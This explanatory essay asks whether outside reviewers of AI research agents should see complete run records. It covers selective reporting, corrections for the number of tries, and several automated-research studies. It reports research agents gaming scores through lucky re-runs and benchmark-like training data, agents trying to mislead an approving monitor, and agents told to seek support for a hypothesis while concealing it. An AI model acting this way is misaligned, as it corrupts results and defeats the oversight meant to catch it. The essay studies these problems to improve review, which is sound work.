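# Should outside reviewers of AI-generated research see every run, including the abandoned ones?

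## What is a complete experiment record, and who would ask for one?

A complete experiment record contains everything a reader would need to reconstruct what a researcher tried, including all the runs, their settings and results, the analyses and the decisions, whether or not they were published. Human scientists seldom share such a record, and few keep one in full. An AI research agent is a system that plans experiments, writes and runs the code, and writes up the results with little human help. It can run hundreds of experiments and describe only one of them, but because it works through software, it can also log nearly every step. It is still an open question whether outside reviewers should see the whole record or whether something shorter would protect them as well.

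### From a question to a paper

Agents differ in how much of the research they do. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as any system that runs on a large language model and chooses its own next action within at least one stage of research, including tools that only propose ideas. The agents that matter most here carry out the whole research process. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides that process into four stages: generating a hypothesis, executing experiments, writing the paper and peer review, which some systems perform on their own drafts.

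The best-known example is the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. A person gives it a broad direction. The system then searches the literature, proposes ideas, drops any that are not new, programs and runs experiments, plots the results and writes the paper. Sakana AI describes the experimental stage as a parallel tree search, in which the system tries several versions of an experiment at once and branches out from them. Such a search leaves many branches out of the paper. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the system produced a passable paper within 15 hours for about $140. The team sent three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop with a high acceptance rate, and one got in.

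A result can have many attempts behind it. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that an agent set up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that sped up the training of a small language model. When Anthropic had its model Claude look for ways to make a small model less deceptive, Claude submitted more than 150 attempts.

### Forty recipes

In a hypothetical case, a developer asks an agent to train a small chatbot to agree less often with users' false statements. The chatbot initially agrees with 30% of them. The agent tries 40 training recipes, each with its own mix of data and settings, and recipe 23 lowers the rate to 21%. The agent writes a paper about recipe 23 and leaves out the other 39.

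A *run* is one execution of an experiment or analysis with fixed code, data and settings. The settings are the run's *configuration*: the model version, the prompt, the data, the hyperparameters (numbers chosen before training starts, such as the learning rate) and the random seed, which fixes the chance elements of training. Changing any of these makes a new run. If the agent had trained every recipe with three different seeds, it would have made 120 runs.

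Suppose that 5 of the 39 other runs crashed, that the agent stopped 6 early because they looked poor, and that 28 finished with worse scores than recipe 23. All 39 are *abandoned runs*, a term that covers runs that failed, runs that the agent stopped, and runs that finished but stayed out of the report. A *run list* gives each run one line, with its configuration, its result and what became of it. Four lines from the invented list might look like this:

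| Run | Configuration | Agreement with false statements | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2,000 examples, learning rate 0.0001, seed 1 | 27% | Finished, left out |
| 22 | 2,000 examples, learning rate 0.01, seed 1 | No score | Crashed when training became unstable |
| 23 | 4,000 examples, learning rate 0.0001, seed 1 | 21% | Reported |
| 24 | 4,000 examples, learning rate 0.0003, seed 1 | 29% at the halfway point | Stopped early |

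Real records are similar. The agent in *Auto-FL-Research* (2026) searches for better ways to train one model across many separate data holders. It writes a row for every candidate with its score, runtime, budget and description, and marks it "keep", "discard" or "crash".

The *trace log* is a much larger, step-by-step record of the agent's messages, tool calls, code and outputs. The run list shows that the agent stopped run 24 halfway, but a reader needs the trace log to learn why.

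### The layers of a record

A complete record has several layers, and published papers expose them very unevenly.

| Layer | In the invented case | In a published paper |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | The question, the recipes to try, the measure of success, the rule for stopping | Rarely, as it stood before the results |
| Run list | 40 lines | Usually the reported runs only |
| Code | Every version of the training and scoring scripts | Often, in the final version |
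| Metrics | Scores and training curves for all 40 runs | For the reported runs |
| Trace logs | Everything the agent wrote, called and received | Seldom |
| Saved model weights | The trained chatbots themselves, as files of numbers | Sometimes, for the best model |
| Discarded analyses | Two other ways of scoring recipe 23, with smaller gains | Almost never |

Readers tend to overlook the bottom row. After the last training run, an agent can keep searching by scoring the same outputs in new ways until one score looks good.

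The plan is another layer of the record. *Preregistration* means fixing and date-stamping a study's plan before anyone knows the results, as medicine now expects for clinical trials. A plan cannot replace the other layers, because an agent that picks its next step as it goes will drift from any plan. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which describes a research assistant that keeps its own laboratory notebook, separates the steps someone planned from the steps that ran. The same paper defines *provenance* through a question about any file: "where did this come from, and could it be obtained again?" For a number in a report, provenance is the link back to the run that produced it.

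Some research teams already keep most of these layers. The agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) commits its plans before the experiments that use them. It keeps a timeline of events and records the request, response and cost of every call to an outside model. It also marks each claim as exploratory or not, and stores digital fingerprints of the files so that later changes can be detected. *LoopTitan* (2026), a study of language-model design by people and agents working together, released 482 run records from 36 days of work, including 31 for runs that failed or were stopped. Its system opens a record before assigning processors to a run, so even runs that fail immediately are recorded.

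Conferences ask for much less. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, uses a checklist to ask authors for the training and test settings, error bars or something equivalent, and the computing power behind each experiment. It encourages authors to release code but does not in general require it. The checklist mentions abandoned runs only once, where it asks authors to disclose whether the whole project used more computing power than the reported experiments did, for instance on failed or preliminary ones. The developer in the invented case could answer "yes" and give no further detail. NAACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, which a language-processing conference used in 2021, went further by asking for the exact number of training and evaluation runs in a hyperparameter search.

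Agent builders differ in how much they disclose. Ding and colleagues read the full papers on 24 working systems and found that 83% released code but only 38% released the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Two thirds disclosed how they had selected their results, but this figure is uncertain because a second coder, who labelled ten of the systems from abstracts alone, agreed with the first on this point only 60% of the time.

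### Exploration, selective reporting and fabrication

The 40 recipes could lead to three quite different papers.

In one, the agent never ran recipe 23 and made up the 21%. A provenance check exposes this fabrication because no run produced the number.

In another, the 21% is real. The code works, and anyone who repeats the run with the same seed should get much the same figure. But the paper leaves out the other 39 recipes because they did worse. This is *selective reporting*, which means reporting some results and omitting others because of how they came out. Checking provenance does not reveal the problem, since the reported number came from a real run. A reader who thinks the agent tried only one recipe will take 21% as a fair measure of that recipe, when part of the gain may be the luck that put it first among 40.

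The third paper uses the same 40 runs and reports the same winner, but it discloses that the agent tried 40 recipes and picked the best. That is honest exploration. Nobody knew beforehand which recipe would work, and a rule against exploring would forbid most useful research. Disclosure lets the reader treat recipe 23 as a promising candidate and discount its score for the size of the search. The agent can also run a *held-out test*, which checks the final choice on data reserved for that purpose. In the invented case, the data would be false statements that were not used to choose among the recipes. If the chatbot agrees with 21% of those as well, the claim is much better supported.

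So exploration and selective reporting can involve exactly the same laboratory work and differ only in the write-up. *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify* (Waks and Glocker, 2026) describes how, without any deception by the agent, failed, cancelled and timed-out runs can drop out of the count while retries are counted as new successes. The paper proposes fixing a list of expected runs in advance. If the plan calls for 24 runs and 20 succeed, the final account must still cover all 24, and any departure from the plan needs either a formal amendment or a label marking the result as exploratory. Crashes belong in the count because they can reveal problems with the method. In run 22 in the table, for example, training became unstable at a high learning rate, which anyone who wants to use the method would like to know.

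Agents also lose results that they don't write down. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI assistance, requires a separate subsection in the agent's report for every experiment, including failures. Without this rule, the results are only in the agent's context window, the text the model can take into account at one time, and they disappear when the software clears or compresses it.

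### Who reviews from outside

An *outside reviewer* is a person or body independent of the developer that assesses the developer's research. Three kinds are relevant here, and each makes different decisions.

Referees for journals and conferences decide whether a paper's evidence supports its claims well enough to publish, and they work mostly from the paper itself. At NeurIPS the main text runs to nine pages. The conference's handbook, NeurIPS (2026), does not require referees to read the supplementary material, though they must keep any code they receive confidential. It also bars agents from authorship and makes the human authors answerable for the entire content. In a heavily automated project, those authors may be vouching for runs that no one has looked at. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code for such research.

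Evaluation groups, such as the non-profit METR or a government's AI safety institute, test AI models and examine developers' claims about them. They have to decide whether anyone should rely on a claim, for example that a new training method has made a model safe enough to release. A selectively reported result does more damage in this setting than in a journal, because a developer may act on it within weeks. Most of these groups see only what the developer agrees to show them.

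Regulators and other official bodies decide whether someone has met a legal duty or broken a rule, and some of them can compel disclosure. The US rule on research misconduct is a detailed model, although it covers federally funded health research and was not written with agents in mind. The rule, issued by the US health department (HHS, 2025), defines the research record broadly enough to include proposals, raw data, laboratory notebooks and reports of lab meetings. Omitting results counts as falsification if it misrepresents the research, so selective reporting can amount to misconduct. Once an allegation passes a first assessment, the institution must promptly secure all the records the case needs, but it does not have to review them fully until a formal investigation. No one can find before that stage that misconduct took place and that it was intentional, knowing or reckless.

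### Everything, or less?

One argument for requiring the complete record is that reviewers can't tell from the results alone whether something has been left out. Waks and Glocker give the example of two identical packages of results, both lacking the same file. One study's approved plan required the file and the other's did not, and no one who sees only the packages can tell which study is at fault. In a small trial with eight faults they had planted, they gave such packages to 18 AI judges. At least 16 judges flagged each fault that showed up as a contradiction inside the package, but only one noticed that a required file of measurements was missing. (The judges were told to abstain when they had too little to go on, and none passed a faulty package as clean.) Any lighter requirement also lets the developer or the agent choose what the reviewer sees, which is the choice in dispute. Keeping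 a log also takes an agent little work. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, recommends logging everything, partly so that people or other models can review it later.

But a full record may be so large that a reviewer finds nothing useful in it. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors checked claims from three research agents against the agents' own traces, and the paper describes evidence that was in the trace but scattered across separate experiments. Storing a full record costs money, and reading it costs more. The record may also reveal trade secrets, personal data or dangerous methods, and a very long one can look complete when it is not. Much of it may be unnecessary. If recipe 23 holds up on a held-out test that the reviewer controls, a 40-line list of runs might tell the reviewer enough about the other 39.

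## What records does an automated alignment study produce, and how many are published?

Claude's more than 150 attempts to make a small model less deceptive were part of a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, which Anthropic released in August 2026. The software kept a transcript of every attempt, but the researchers published less than they recorded, even though they took more care over honest reporting than most. They had teams of Claude agents work on ten alignment failures, which are ways a model acts against what its developers or users want. These included deception, sycophancy (caving to a user who is wrong) and jailbreaks (complying with a disguised harmful request). For each failure, the agents had to invent a training method that reduced it in a model of 2 to 7 billion parameters without making the model much worse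 at other things.

### From literature survey to leaderboard

Before each search, four agents survey the literature and write up earlier methods as short recipes in a shared file. Five research agents then work on the same failure in parallel, for up to 48 hours or until their scores stop improving. Each starts with a briefing that contains a definition of the failure, the rules and the names of the benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) that will be used to measure progress, but not the questions themselves.

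From there, an agent repeats one cycle. It reads the survey and the other agents' results, searches the web, ranks a few candidate methods and picks one. Before training anything, it writes a "mini-paper" with an abstract, a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the settings. The software locks this text under a permanent identifier and later attaches it to the method's score, so the agent cannot change its rationale after seeing the result.

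Next, a monitor, itself a Claude model, reads the training code to check that the method uses no benchmark data and copies nothing from a stronger model. Another monitor compares the code with the mini-paper and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the mini-paper omits a detail needed to repeat the run. Approval covers only that exact version of the code.

The agent then trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor and hands it to a separate evaluator. For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance to a perfect score the training covered:

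share of gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of the failure's three to five benchmarks, so a method that leaves even one benchmark score unchanged gets zero. The evaluator also disqualifies any method that significantly lowers the model's results in general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. The agent posts its score and a copy of its code to a shared forum, and a leaderboard ranks all the methods. The agent then begins the next cycle in a fresh session with a memory file of what it has tried.

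A completed cycle produces a mini-paper, an approval decision, a code snapshot, a trained model, a set of scores and a trace log.

The frozen mini-paper works like a preregistration for one method, but it doesn't limit how many methods the agents try. If they freeze 150 mini-papers and their developer publishes only the one with the top score, that mini-paper will look the same as if the agents had tried nothing else. The whole set would be far more useful to an outsider, because every method that reached training has a mini-paper that predates its score.

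### 1,601 methods and ten winners

The agents produced 1,601 methods across the ten failures. A chart by Chen and colleagues gives the number for each failure, from 44 for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants) to 221 for sycophancy. The winning methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap.

The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. But the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, as with recipe 23, choosing the highest score biases the figure upwards. The scores are also noisy because the average benchmark has about 200 test examples. On deception,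 Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the gap in the search it charts and 85% on average over several searches. The repeated searches make a fluke unlikely but don't remove the bias, because the average uses only the best score from each search.

The counts in the chart add up to 1,660, which is 59 more than the total in the text, and Chen and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cause may be trivial, and a reader with the run list could probably find it in minutes.

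The 1,601 methods are also only part of the project. In another experiment, on jailbreaks, the agents proposed 1,188 methods and trained and scored 453 of them. Chen and colleagues do not say what happened to the other 735. Two week-long searches on larger models added 341 and at least 227 submissions, and a search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 added more than 50. The total is over 3,400 methods, excluding several experiments for which the researchers give no exact count.

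### Choosing a method and testing it

Each failure had one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The evaluator stored this benchmark's data under a separate user account that the agents had no permission to read. Chen and colleagues took the top three methods on each leaderboard and chose the one that did best on this hidden benchmark for further testing. Because they used the benchmark to choose the method, the method's score on it was no longer unbiased, so they call it a validation set.

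The held-out test was an audit with Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and tries to draw out bad behaviour over a conversation of one, three or five turns. An AI judge then rates the worst moment from 1 to 10, with lower scores safer. Nobody used these ratings to choose a method. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

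One result on the hidden benchmark was free of this selection. The researchers also looked at the top-ranked method on each leaderboard, regardless of its hidden score, and it beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures.

In another experiment, a team of agents could see its score on only one benchmark for prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in the material a model reads). Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, so it made the model worse on the second. A reader who saw every run's score on the first benchmark, and not just the winning score, would still have had no warning of this.

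The researchers also audited a few losing methods. On deception, the winner lowered the untrained model's rating from 7.5 to 5.7, but a method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4. On prompt injection, the untrained model was rated 8.7, the mid-leaderboard method 2.5 and the winner 2.1. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each of two failures are too few to settle whether climbing the top half of a leaderboard makes a model safer. They could make the comparison only because they had kept the losing methods. To extend it to the other eight failures, an outsider would need those methods' code or trained models.

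### The check for cheating

After the searches, an AI judge went through every transcript in pieces and rated each piece for suspicion from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread in full any transcript with a piece rated 4 or higher. Chen and colleagues report cheating in 39 of the 1,601 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26, the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a lucky score. Ten involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved an attempt to mislead the monitor that approves proposals. Some transcripts fell into more than one category. One of the 39 methods, a lucky re-run, reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

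The most common offence was a form of selective reporting. A reviewer could detect much of it from a run list with code versions, without reading a transcript, because the same code would appear several times with different scores. The reviewer would need the trace log to detect the other offences, which concern what the agent intended and how it described its plans.

Outsiders have the counts and a few short quotations. They cannot tell how many cases the check missed, and the researchers offer no estimate. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the check caught most of them because this model's misbehaviour still tends to appear in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may differ. The research agents and the model that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share a blind spot. A random sample of the transcripts that passed the check would let someone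 else look for one.

### What an outsider can see

The public record consists of a long report with appendices, the software that ran the agents, and a code repository. Chen and colleagues describe the repository as "Code and benchmarks" and do not mention releasing run records there.

| Record | What the study produced | What the report offers or announces | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature surveys | A shared file for each search | One abridged entry | Mostly missing |
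| Briefings | One for each failure | The template, with excerpts from one | Summarised |
| Mini-papers | One for each method | One nearly complete, one abridged | Mostly missing |
| Code | The agents' software and a snapshot of each method | The software and the benchmarks | Partly public |
| Approval decisions | A verdict on each proposal | The rules, but no count of rejections | Missing |
| Scores | Results on every benchmark for each scored method | A chart with a dot for each method | Summarised |
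| Trained models | One for each trained method | No release | Missing |
| Trace logs | 1,601 transcripts from the main searches | A few short quotations | Missing |
| Cheating verdicts | A rating for each transcript | Counts by category and the rating scale | Summarised |
| Petri audits | Conversations and ratings | Average ratings and an outline of the instructions | Summarised |

The chart of scores is nearly a run list. It shows every method in order, with its score, and marks those that failed the capability check. Readers can see how large the search was and how widely the scores varied, which few papers let them do. But the dots have no labels, and readers cannot find out which method a dot represents, whether two dots share the same code, or why a method did badly.

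Two mini-papers out of 1,601 do little to fill that gap. The nearly complete one describes the top-ranked deception method on a leaderboard, so it isn't typical. The abridged one, on sycophancy, may not be typical either. It doesn't mention activation steering (adjusting a model's internal signals), which 74% of the methods in the sycophancy search used.

The appendices do contain findings that weaken the headline claims. Chen and colleagues write in the main text that the reported methods preserve general capability, but they show in an appendix that instruction-following scores fell for all ten methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. They explain that their check reliably detects only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, so it can rule out a collapse but not a smaller decline.

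They also report the methods rejected in the week-long searches. On one of the larger models, the best accepted submission scored 21.61. The highest-scoring submission scored 48.02, but the evaluator rejected it because the model had begun to refuse too many harmless requests. Of the 73 rejections in that search, 69 involved this fault. Those abandoned runs show that much of the apparent safety came from unhelpfulness, and reporting this took only a two-column table and a paragraph.

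The researchers made some decisions before the agents started, and no agent's log would cover them. They inspected candidate benchmarks by hand before admitting them, and for each failure they chose the model with the most room to improve. They publish their criteria but don't list the benchmarks and models they rejected. A complete experiment record would have to include these choices too, because they affect how large a gain the agents could report.

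### The April study

An earlier Anthropic project released less to outsiders. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, had nine Claude agents work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when only a weaker one is available to teach it. The score runs from 0, where the strong model does no better than its teacher, to 1, where it does as well as it would if trained on correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

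These agents wrote no frozen mini-papers and followed no set procedure, because the team had found that fixed steps made them less effective. They could also submit results for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues concede that this in effect turned their test set into a validation set, and that agents picked out the luckiest random seeds. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the team detected and disqualified entries that gamed the task, but does not give the number. Neither account gives the number of methods the agents tried or how often they submitted results. Readers of the August study can discount its best score for a search of about 150 methods, but they lack the figures to do the same for the April result.

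The team tested two of the agents' methods on new kinds of task. The better one scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which supports the claim that it found something real, though the coding score is much lower than the headline result. A trial on Anthropic's own training systems produced no significant gain. The two accounts differ on which method that trial used. Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective, while Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. Provenance records would settle which method was used, and the answer affects how discouraging the null result is.

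Wen and colleagues released their code, datasets, baselines and test environment. They also outline five of the agents' methods, which scored from 0.62 to 0.93, but not the best one, which scored 0.97. They argue persuasively that publishing a searchable archive of the agents' negative results would spare the next researcher the same failures. They stored the important logs outside the agents' workspace so that no agent could accidentally delete them, but they do not announce a release of those logs.

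Other researchers have published their agents' transcripts. The AI Safety and Alignment Group, an academic team in Tübingen, Germany, hosts public collections of them, including one from PostTrainBench. PostTrainBench tests whether agents can improve a language model with further training, which is much the same job Anthropic's agents did in August.

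## How far can unreported runs inflate a result?

The more runs a winning score is chosen from, the more luck contributes to it, even when every run is honest. Two short calculations show how large this effect is and which parts of the record a reviewer needs in order to correct for it.

### False positives

Researchers often judge a method with a significance test. They calculate how often chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as theirs and, by convention, call the result significant if that figure is below 5%. A method with no effect therefore has a 5% chance of producing a significant result, called a false positive.

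Suppose an agent tests N methods, none of which works, and the outcome of each test has no bearing on the others. If the threshold is α, each method has a probability of 1 − α of failing, as it should. The probability that all of them fail is (1 − α)^N, and in every other case at least one passes:

chance of at least one false positive = 1 − (1 − α)^N

With α at 5%, the chance that at least one worthless method passes is 5% for one test, 64% for 20 independent tests and 99.95% for 150. Of 150 worthless methods, seven or eight will pass on average. A reviewer who knows the number of tests, N, can compensate by dividing the threshold by N, a method called the Bonferroni correction. For 150 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.033%. The correction holds even if the tests are related, but so strict a threshold also rejects many methods that work.

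### The best of 150 equal methods

Machine-learning papers more often report a score than a test. Suppose an agent tries 150 training methods that are all equally good. Each gives a model a true accuracy of 70%, meaning the accuracy it would reach on an endless supply of questions, and the agent scores each model on 200 questions. (Anthropic's search for ways to reduce deception was of roughly this size.) The standard error, which is the typical gap between a measured score and the true one, is

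√(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or about 3.2 points.

The 150 scores will average about 70%. If their errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the largest error will on average be about 2.65 standard errors above zero, or 8.6 points here. The agent would report an accuracy of nearly 79% for a method that is no better than the other 149.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one false positive | Average lead of the best score, in standard errors | The same lead in points, with 200 questions |
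|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 87% | 2.16 | 7.0 |
| 150 | 99.95% | 2.65 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 3.24 | 10.5 |

The inflation grows slowly with the number of tries. If a developer made 300 tries but reported only 150, the correction would be off by only about 0.7 points. The size of the test matters much more, since a test with a quarter as many questions would double the inflation.

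Giving one system more tries than another can also produce a false winner. In an experiment in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026), two systems had identical true performance, but one got more tries. Reporting the best score inflated that system's result by 1.5 points when it had 3 tries and by 4.0 points when it had 50. In further comparisons, the system with more tries came out ahead 71% to 88% of the time.

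### Shared luck and real differences

The 8.6 points are close to a worst case, because they assume that the methods' errors are independent. In practice all 150 models answer the same 200 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score rises together, which doesn't help any one method overtake the rest. Only the part of the error that is peculiar to each method can do that. If the errors of any two methods have a correlation of ρ, the inflation becomes

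2.65 × 3.2 × √(1 − ρ) points,

which is 6.1 points for a correlation of 0.5 and 2.7 for a correlation of 0.9. Variants of one recipe tend to be right and wrong on the same questions, so high correlations are plausible. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) found that image classifiers resemble one another closely enough to make a much-used test set last longer than simple theory predicts.

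In *Winning by Peeking*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) measured the effect in their own software, which automatically searches for a good model for a given dataset. The software had appeared to beat two established rivals on 57% of 513 datasets. But it had scored every candidate model on the test data and reported the best score, whereas the rivals used the test data only once. It had also overrun its time limit. When Zhang and Zhao fixed both faults and re-ran part of the comparison, the win rate on that part fell from 59.4% to 34.3%. The inflation from picking the best test score reached only 0.27 points of accuracy, about a fifth of what a common formula for independent errors predicts, but it accounted for 4.8 points of the drop in win rate because a small bias can change the winner when scores are close.

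Real differences between methods matter too. If some of the 150 are better than others, the winner probably owes part of its lead to merit. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for that part. Let s² be the variance of the methods' true quality and e² the variance of their separate errors:

real share of the winner's lead over the average = s² / (s² + e²)

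If true accuracy in the example varied as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points, the winner would score about 12 points above the average, and half of that lead would be real. A reviewer therefore needs to know how much of the spread in scores is noise.

Hu and Tang tested their model on a loop in which small language models rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. They also scored the results on 600 questions that the loop never used. When the loop used 16 questions to choose among rewrites, the final score overstated true accuracy by 13 to 20 points. With 256 questions, the overstatement was 1 to 5 points.

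### Scoring the winner again

The simplest remedy is to score the winner on new questions. The winning method came first partly because chance raised its score on the old questions. The new questions weren't used to choose it, so chance is as likely to lower its score on them as to raise it. In the example, the winner's average score on 200 new questions would be 70%, and the 8.6 points would disappear. The reviewer wouldn't need to know how many methods the agent had tried.

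The new score is still noisy. Hu and Tang found that 64 fresh questions removed the average bias from a loop's reported gain, but that a single estimate was typically off by about 6 points. The agent must also choose the winner before it sees the fresh score. If it rescores 20 finalists and reports the best, the score is inflated again, by the amount expected from picking the best of 20. Fresh questions of the same kind remove only the inflation caused by luck, and don't show whether the method works on a different benchmark.

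### The expected best score

A search can produce misleading results even without luck in the test data. If one team tries 5 settings for its model and another tries 500, the second team may win only because it searched longer. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Show Your Work* that researchers report the expected best score for each number of tries, as well as the best score they found.

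Suppose a team has run a search and kept all its scores. For any score v, let P(V ≤ v) be the share of runs that scored v or less, and P(V < v) the share that scored less than v. If someone draws n runs at random, the chance that all of them score v or less is P(V ≤ v)^n. Subtracting the chance that all score below v leaves the chance that the best of them is exactly v. The expected best score is the average of the possible values, weighted by those chances:

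E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

For instance, if four runs scored 60, 65, 70 and 80, the best of two has a 1/16 chance of being 60, 3/16 of being 65, 5/16 of being 70 and 7/16 of being 80. The expected best score is 72.8, compared with 68.8 for a single try. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that this estimate tends to be too low and derived an unbiased one. Part of the bias arises because the formula allows the same run to be drawn twice. Without those draws, the expected best score in this example is 74.2.

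The formula requires the score of every run, not just the best one. It also assumes that the team picked its settings at random. An agent that uses each result to choose its next experiment violates that assumption, so its curve describes only that particular search.

The number of tries can change which model looks better. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple text classifier with a neural network and found that the classifier was the better choice with fewer than 10 tries, while the network was better with more. Few papers gave readers enough information to work this out. Of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of the best settings, but only 10% reported the number of tries and only 10% reported the distribution of scores.

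### Which facts permit a correction

In finance, the deflated Sharpe ratio corrects for the number of strategies tried, and it can be calculated directly from a log. Investors rate a trading strategy by its Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by how much the returns vary. Anyone who tests enough strategies on past prices will find one with a high ratio, so the deflated version compares the winner with the best ratio expected from N strategies without skill, instead of with zero. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) applied it to strategies built on AI models, using a log of 545 trials. With 139 days of test data, a strategy needed a daily ratio above 0.26 to pass, and none came close. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) takes both the number of trials and the variance of their scores from an automatic log of an AI-driven search, so neither depends on the researchers' own estimate.

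To correct a best score, a reviewer needs to know the number of tries, the spread of their scores, and the rule for choosing among them.

The number of tries should include every run that could have produced the best score. That excludes runs that crashed without a score but includes runs that the agent stopped because they looked poor. For the 40 chatbot recipes, leaving out the 5 crashes makes almost no difference. The spread of scores should be reported with enough detail to separate noise from real differences. Reviewers can estimate the noise roughly from the size of the test, and more accurately from the results on each question, which show how much the methods' errors overlap.

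How to calculate the inflation depends on how the reported run was chosen. Anthropic's researchers ran a much larger search, but they used their hidden benchmark to choose among only three finalists for each failure. The winner's score on that benchmark is therefore inflated by as much as a best-of-3 choice would inflate it, which is less than one standard error.

Much of a complete experiment record has no bearing on this correction. The reviewer does not need the agent's reasons for each attempt, its messages, the losing methods' code or their trained weights. Intent is irrelevant as well. An agent that picks the highest score innocently inflates it exactly as much as one that means to deceive. (*Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes agents that submitted the best of many near-identical runs and barely disclosed it.)

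The correction is only approximate when a search builds on its own results. Hu and Tang's formula fits the first round of their loop on average, but not after the loop reuses the same questions to judge later rewrites. They conclude that the accumulated inflation has to be measured on held-out data. For most searches by research agents, then, a test on fresh data is more reliable than a correction calculated from the list of runs.

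### Many AI analysts, one dataset

A study of past elections or share prices has only the data that already exist, so the search for a result takes place in the analysis. An analyst has to decide which cases to exclude, what to measure, what to adjust for and how to calculate the uncertainty. Each choice may have several defensible options, and the combination chosen can change the conclusion. When 29 human teams used the same data to examine whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, 20 found significant evidence of bias and 9 did not.

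Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, repeated that exercise with AI agents on the football data and two other datasets. They used four language models and five personas, which are instructions that set the agent's attitude to the hypothesis. The personas ranged from a sceptic to an analyst told to find the strongest possible support and not to mention this in the report. All agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity. An AI auditor read the transcripts of all 4,946 runs and passed 67% of them. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the two extreme personas by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The auditor rejected over half of the runs by the two personas told to seek support, which reduced this difference but did not eliminate it. Telling an agent only that the hypothesis was plausible or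 implausible had a modest effect.

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), Miao, Pritchard and Zou recorded how such differences arise. They posed four questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. They gave AI agents opposing beliefs but told them all to analyse the data rigorously. For each belief, 20 agents each ran ten rounds of ten analyses and chose one of the 100 to report. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even after Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to break any link between immigration and attitudes.

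The opposing agents got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results then diverged as each explored analyses that suited its belief, and the final choice of analysis widened the gap. Reviewers who saw only a summary of the reported analysis could rarely object. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the 160 reports, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40.

Agents that aren't assigned a belief also disagree. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 agents the same ten years of trading data for one investment fund and asked how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found that it grew 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6% a year. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the answers on volume. A reader who knows about that choice can make sense of the disagreement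 without seeing 150 reports.

Write-ups do not always include the important choices. In *ForkSCOPE*, Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) built a tool that reads the code of many analyses and identifies where they differ. They applied it, at a cost of $804, to 204 of the football analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents and 19 by human teams. It found 317 decision points, of which 17 were both common and contested. Repeating the last step on identical input gave anywhere from 281 to 317 decision points, but the frequently visited ones were stable. How the analyst calculated the standard errors had the most influence on the verdict. The reports left out about 7% to 9% of the decisions in the code, though this figure roughly doubled when a different model did the reading. To see what varied, a reviewer therefore needs the code for the listed analyses, or at least settings taken from it.

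Choices made before the analysis can inflate a result as much. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied social scientists' use of language models to label texts. They found that a researcher could get a significant result for 94.4% of the false hypotheses by choosing among 18 models and a few prompt wordings. They recommend reporting every combination of model and prompt tried.

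### Estimating the spread from logged analyses

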